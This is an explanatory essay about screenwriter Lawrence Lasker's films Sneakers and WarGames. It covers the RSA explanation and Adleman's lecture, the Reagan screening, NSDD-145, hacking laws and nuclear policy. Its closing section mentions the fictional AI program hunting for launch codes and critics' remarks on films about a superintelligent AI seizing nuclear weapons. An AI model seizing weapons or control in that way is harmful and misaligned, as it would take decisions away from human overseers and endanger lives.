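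To find the secret power, the owner first subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 58 × 82 = 4,756. The secret power times the published 3 must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4,756. The number 3,171 works because 3 × 3,171 = 9,513, which is 2 × 4,756 + 1. An eavesdropper who sees only 4,897 and 3 has to factor 4,897 before doing the same calculation.

That takes a minute with a pocket calculator, so real users choose far bigger primes. If each has 300 digits, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but dividing the product by every smaller prime would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods exist but are still much too slow for numbers that size. Anyone with a fast method could work out the secret power from the published numbers, then read the owner's messages and forge the owner's digital signature.

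A box like Janek's would therefore break RSA. It wouldn't directly break the many ciphers that use a secret key both sides already share, because those don't depend on factoring. But computers often use RSA to send each other those shared keys, so the damage would spread well beyond RSA. The box in the film also has limits, as Martin finally realizes that it works only on American systems.

Science News' *Robert Redford film foretold Shor's quantum computing bombshell* connects the box with the mathematician Peter Shor's discovery, two years after the film, that a quantum computer could break such codes. The filmmakers imagined the consequence correctly, but "foretold" overstates the connection because the breakthrough in Janek's lecture is in number theory and has nothing to do with quantum physics.

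### Adleman and the lecture

Adleman wrote that lecture. In *My involvement with the movie Sneakers*, he recalls that Lasker phoned him at the University of Southern California some time after *WarGames* and visited to discuss a possible film about cryptography. Lasker mentioned that he was also considering a film about "frozen" patients who wake up after many years. Adleman said that sounded a lot more interesting, and Lasker "disappeared" until *Awakenings* came out.

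Adleman tells this story as a joke, and his advice can't have been the origin of *Awakenings*, because the producers had approached Sacks in 1979. But the story is evidence that Lasker was developing both films at once and was personally looking for experts for *Sneakers*.

Lasker returned when *Sneakers* was well under way and asked Adleman to write the words and slides for a scene in which a researcher announces a breakthrough in factoring. Lasker offered money, but Adleman asked instead that his wife, Lori, meet Redford. Adleman put in the number field sieve, which he calls the fastest factoring method known, and added a fantasy about more advanced mathematics. He was especially pleased with the phrase "a breakthrough of Gaussian proportions", a tribute to the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss.

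Adleman spent a long time making handsome slides on his Macintosh. Lasker had a crew member redraw them by hand because he thought they would look more realistic, and Adleman admits Lasker was right. A physics professor at the college where they filmed the scene said the slides didn't show mathematics at all and offered to redraw them for a small fee, but Lasker declined. The Adlemans met Redford for about five minutes, and Lori was too star-struck to say much more than hello.

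Sacks always describes Lasker and Parkes as a pair, but Adleman mentions only Lasker. The calls to Adleman, the request for a realistic lecture and the decision about the slides are therefore the parts of these two productions most safely credited to Lasker alone, though Parkes may have approved them or been busy with something else. These actions are very much in character for Lasker, who had telephoned the Stanford Research Institute and pestered the Air Force in the same way for *WarGames*.

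### The release of Sneakers

Universal released *Sneakers* on September 11, 1992. It cost $23 million and grossed about $105 million worldwide, nearly matching *Awakenings* on a smaller budget. Rosenbaum, who had disliked the devices in *Awakenings*, doubted that *Sneakers* was art but considered it very well-crafted entertainment. The Austin Chronicle's review called it one of the cleverest updates of the caper film in years. Roger Ebert, who preferred *Awakenings*, gave *Sneakers* two and a half stars and called it entertaining at times but thin. In the New York Times, Vincent Canby wrote that the film seemed to have been buried alive for twenty years.

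## The Reagan screening and Lasker's later public appearances

### Getting the film to Camp David

On Saturday, June 4, 1983, the day after *WarGames* opened, Ronald and Nancy Reagan watched it at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. Lasker says he arranged the screening. According to *On June 3, 1983, "WarGames" premiered*, a post on the forum Democratic Underground, he told the story to Wired in 2008. He has since told it to MEL Magazine and on StarTalk, and those two versions differ.

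Lasker gives the longer account in MEL Magazine. He says that Reagan gave a speech at Yale during his senior year and that he went up to Mrs. Reagan afterward. She called her husband over, and Lasker, bearded and long-haired in a bomber jacket, gave the couple a tour of the campus. "Ten years later", shortly before *WarGames* opened, he was on the Santa Monica freeway when he saw Nancy Reagan in a motorcade, and she saw him. He signaled that he would call her, and the next day he phoned her office and set up the screening.

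On StarTalk, Lasker remembers that the Reagans were always the first to arrive at his parents' Saturday parties, at exactly seven. He says he "happened to run into Nancy Reagan" and told her about the film, and she said, "let's screen it." He doesn't mention the freeway or the phone call in this version, and the screening is her idea instead of his. Both accounts can be true if she suggested it on the phone and Lasker shortened the story for the podcast.

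Nobody else confirms Lasker's part in the screening. Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, watched the film with the Reagans but doesn't mention how they got it. The White House log, in the Reagan Library's *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), records only that the couple watched it. They had seen *Return of the Jedi* on Thursday and, on Friday, *The Star Chamber*, which didn't reach cinemas until August. Lasker probably made the call, but the White House clearly had no trouble getting new films, and the Reagans might have seen *WarGames* without his help.

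Weinberg told MEL Magazine that when the general on screen shouted "Get me the president!", everyone looked at the phone beside the Reagans. After the film the room was quiet until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" If Weinberg remembers correctly, she asked the famous question four days before her husband did. The president's doctor said yes, he had done it himself, referring to the scene in which the hero gets a pay phone to work with the ring top of a soda can.

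### The question to General Vessey

On Wednesday, June 8, Reagan met congressional leaders in the Cabinet Room. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, he put down his index cards, asked if anyone had seen *WarGames* and described the plot at length, while some legislators suppressed smiles. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey promised to look into it, and came back a week later and said, "the problem is much worse than you think."

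The Reagan Library's *Presidential Briefing Papers* (1983) support Kaplan's description of the meeting. The list of participants includes Vessey, and a memo names sixteen members of Congress who attended, the same number Kaplan gives. Kaplan also places the secretary of state in the room, but the list has his deputy. The schedule allowed twenty minutes for discussion, so Reagan had time to retell a film. But neither these papers nor the diary mentions *WarGames*. The exchange with Vessey is known from Kaplan's *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016) and his book, and he drew on interviews for the story.

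Lasker's account on StarTalk is less precise. He says Reagan raised the film at a "meeting of his generals", but most of the guests were politicians and Vessey is the only general on the list. Later in the episode, one of the writers says the generals begged Reagan to stop because they wanted to see the film themselves. Kaplan's account, in which the audience was skeptical, is easier to believe.

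Vessey got his answer quickly because his staff passed the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense who had once worked at the NSA and knew how easily outsiders could get into computers. Experts had been arguing about that risk since Willis Ware warned of it in 1967, when the chief scientist of ARPANET, the Pentagon's early computer network, begged his superiors not to burden the project with a security requirement.

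Kevin Bankston, the technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that the Defense Department had ignored Ware for years and that the film got his warning to the top. He is largely right about the film, but some officials had been paying attention before Reagan asked. Toward the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency, the NSA had set up a Computer Security Center to test the department's hardware and software.

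### NSDD-145

Reagan's question led to fifteen months of memos, studies and meetings. They ended on September 17, 1984, when he signed NSDD-145, a confidential directive on the security of government telecommunications and computers. Kaplan describes it as the first White House directive to discuss what people now call cyber warfare. It warned that hostile intelligence agencies were already breaking into these systems "extensively" and that terrorists and criminals could do the same.

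Latham drafted the directive and put the NSA in charge. The agency's director would approve all security standards and equipment, and Latham would chair the committee that developed policy. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected that an agency meant to spy on foreigners should have no such role in the lives of Americans. Congress passed his bill, which took that power away from the NSA. When computer break-ins again concerned senior officials about a dozen years later, those officials had forgotten the directive or had never heard of it.

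NSDD-145 also dealt with only half of the film's plot, the threat from hackers. In Kaplan's account, Reagan asked whether an outsider could break into military computers, not whether a computer should control the missiles. The film's warning about automation doesn't seem to have changed any policy. David Scott Lewis, the hacker who advised the writers, told MEL Magazine that after Reagan saw the film "more humans were put in the loop" and both superpowers took their systems more offline. But Lewis gives no evidence for this, and Kaplan's description of the directive doesn't mention launch procedures.

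### The computer-crime laws

NSDD-145 was an order from the president to the government. Only Congress could make hacking a federal crime, and it did so separately, passing the first federal provisions against hacking in 1984 as part of a larger crime bill. In 1986 it passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is still the main federal law on hacking.

Many accounts conflate the directive and the laws. In *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller*, Trock (2026) credits the film with "America's first cybersecurity laws" after the Camp David screening. On StarTalk, Parkes traces many of today's cybersecurity laws to the same evening. In New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), Bankston wrote that Vessey's answer led both to changes at the Pentagon and to an anti-hacking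 law. He was more careful in MEL Magazine, where he described "two strands" of policy.

Bankston says that congressional committees watched clips from *WarGames* at hearings on the hacking bills, and that the film was described there as a realistic picture of the threat. One of the writers says on StarTalk that the studio, MGM, also screened the film for Congress. Neither event depended on Reagan, because millions of people had seen the film in cinemas by 1984.

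Lasker's call to Nancy Reagan's office may therefore have helped to produce NSDD-145, but the laws had more to do with the film's popularity. The clips show that legislators found *WarGames* a useful illustration, but not that Congress would have left hacking alone without it. In WFDD's *The history of Hollywood and national security* (2026), the historian Julian Zelizer makes the more cautious claim that the film helped ordinary viewers imagine problems the new computers might create.

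### Reagan and nuclear weapons

Some of the film's admirers say it helped turn Reagan toward reducing nuclear weapons. On StarTalk, one of the guests says the film "led to his trying to reduce the threat of nuclear war". The transcript doesn't name its speakers, and the context doesn't show whether Lasker or Parkes said this.

The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2023* (2023) makes the same case for two films, *WarGames* and *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas. It says both "played a profound role in reducing the threat of nuclear war". Its specific evidence for *WarGames* is NSDD-145, which it wrongly dates to eighteen months, rather than fifteen, after Reagan saw the film. Its evidence about arms control concerns only *The Day After*, which more than 100 million Americans watched in November 1983. The institute says Reagan's memoirs show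 that this film changed his mind and led him to sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

Weinberg told MEL Magazine that it is "just not true" that films influenced Reagan's policy toward the Soviet Union or his efforts to get rid of nuclear weapons. He said Reagan watched them for entertainment and had formed his opinions long before.

Weinberg seems to contradict himself in an opinion piece that The Washington Times published on June 5, 2018. He writes that he watched hundreds of films with Reagan and knew of only one, *WarGames*, that "impacted his thinking" as president. He adds that the film "reinforced" what Reagan already believed and didn't make him "anti-nuke", and he also uses "reinforced" in MEL Magazine. In both places he maintains that the film troubled Reagan without changing his policy. His denial is more convincing because he had written a book about the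 Camp David film nights, which gave him some reason to make the films sound important.

In the newspaper, he also speculates that *WarGames* may have been in the back of Reagan's mind at the 1986 summit in Reykjavik, where Reagan refused to give up his "Star Wars" missile-defense plan. He offers no evidence for this, and the film can't have inspired the plan itself, which came first.

The dates mostly support Weinberg. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes Reagan as one of the most nuclear-averse presidents of the Cold War when discussing a briefing he received in February 1982, more than a year before he saw *WarGames*.

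On June 8, minutes after the meeting with Vessey and the congressional leaders, Reagan went out to the Rose Garden and announced a new American position in the strategic arms talks. He would relax a proposed limit on the number of missiles while still seeking to hold each side to 5,000 warheads. According to the Reagan Library papers, the change came from the Scowcroft Commission, a panel on nuclear strategy, and from consultations with Congress. Reagan had discussed the panel's report with congressional leaders on May 19. His National Security Council reviewed the position on June 7, three days after the screening. *WarGames* could have been on his mind by then, but the work had started well before he saw it.

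Nicholas Meyer, who directed *The Day After*, says on StarTalk that Reagan came to power believing in a "winnable nuclear war". Kaplan partly supports this, writing that an early briefing on American penetration of Soviet military communications gave Reagan the impression that the United States could win a war, perhaps quickly. Reagan may have both dreaded nuclear war and thought the United States would win it.

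If so, Reagan had a view to change, but Kaplan places the change in his second term, especially after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Weinberg also stresses Gorbachev, because the earlier Soviet leaders kept dying before Reagan could make progress with them.

Bankston's best argument for Hollywood's influence is that Reagan took other science fiction seriously besides *WarGames*. Reagan told Gorbachev in private that their countries would unite if aliens invaded. He also borrowed language for his missile-defense speech from reports by a group of science-fiction writers and aerospace experts led by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. But the group gave him written policy advice, which is a much more direct influence than a film.

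### Lasker in public since 2008

Lasker's known public appearances since *Sneakers* have all been about *WarGames*. A photograph in a March 2026 copy of his Wikipedia entry shows him at a screening in 2008, the film's twenty-fifth anniversary. The writers' lunch at Google, where many employees considered *WarGames* an important early film, may have been around the same time, but Parkes couldn't remember when it was. MEL Magazine had published its interview with Lasker by March 2020.

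On November 13, 2023, the Future of Life Institute announced its award to Lasker and Parkes. It also honored three people behind *The Day After*: Meyer, the screenwriter Edward Hume and the ABC executive Brandon Stoddard. The award is for people who improved the world without much recognition at the time. That description doesn't quite fit Lasker and Parkes, who received an Oscar nomination for the *WarGames* script, though the nomination wasn't for their effect on policy.

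The Future of Life Institute quoted Parkes in its press release but not Lasker. Parkes said their research had led them to "the undeniable truth about the existential threat posed by nuclear weapons". The institute lists two articles as coverage of the films' anniversary, but both focus on other films. CNN's headline is about *The Day After*, and the Los Angeles Times' *The three filmmakers who saved the world* (2023) is about the makers of *The Day After*, *Testament* and *Threads*.

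Lasker and Parkes then recorded the StarTalk episode with its host, Neil deGrasse Tyson. Lasker seems to have made no public appearances from 2024 to 2026.

### Lasker on nuclear weapons, automation and AI

Lasker's plainest statement about automation is still his comment to MEL Magazine about keeping humans in the loop. He was describing the message of a script written forty years earlier, and he didn't extend it from nuclear weapons to other weapons or AI in general.

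Lasker mostly tells stories when he talks about nuclear danger. He recalls the false alert on the evening news and Reagan's alarm that "a kid could start World War III by accident". He doesn't call for disarmament or any other nuclear policy in the remarks that are certainly his.

The StarTalk conversation contains several stronger opinions, but few can be attributed to Lasker. The speaker is clearly Lasker when he talks about his parents' parties or his Santa Monica apartment, and clearly Parkes when he refers to "Larry". Someone says that mutual assured destruction, the threat that each side would destroy the other, "worked". That would be a striking view for Lasker to hold, but the speaker could be Parkes or one of the hosts.

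The episode's most interesting idea about AI is that Joshua, the program in *WarGames*, might have survived online and been learning ever since. The speaker appears to be Parkes, because he mentions sequels that people have suggested to "Larry and I". He also thinks films about AI still depend on old tropes and that the real issue is much more complex.

Tyson makes the firmest statement about weapons. He had served on a Pentagon advisory board that accepted the use of AI to identify targets but insisted that a human make any decision to kill. One of the writers responds by describing the opening of *WarGames* but doesn't say whether he agrees with the board. When Tyson asks what film the world needs now, one guest says he has been thinking about it but has no definitive answer. The guest may be Lasker, since the longer reply that follows sounds like Parkes. There is no record of Lasker giving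 a developed view of present-day AI.

### WarGames in the 2026 debate

Other people now use *WarGames* to talk about AI and nuclear command. In *Nuclear War on Film* (Anderson, Parcover and Wiley, 2026), a podcast from the defense website War on the Rocks, Justin Anderson of the National Defense University discusses it and two other films alongside AI's effect on nuclear escalation. Garrett Gross, a security officer at Portnox, uses *WarGames* in an undated IT Brew article to ask where people should remain involved when AI makes decisions. Joshua Keating, a Vox correspondent who discussed AI in nuclear command in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* (2026), is more critical of the genre. Popverse quoted him in late 2025 remarks as saying that such films "fall a little short" because they tend to be about a superintelligent AI seizing the weapons. His criticism applies more to WOPR's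 hunt for the launch codes than to the false attack on NORAD's screens.
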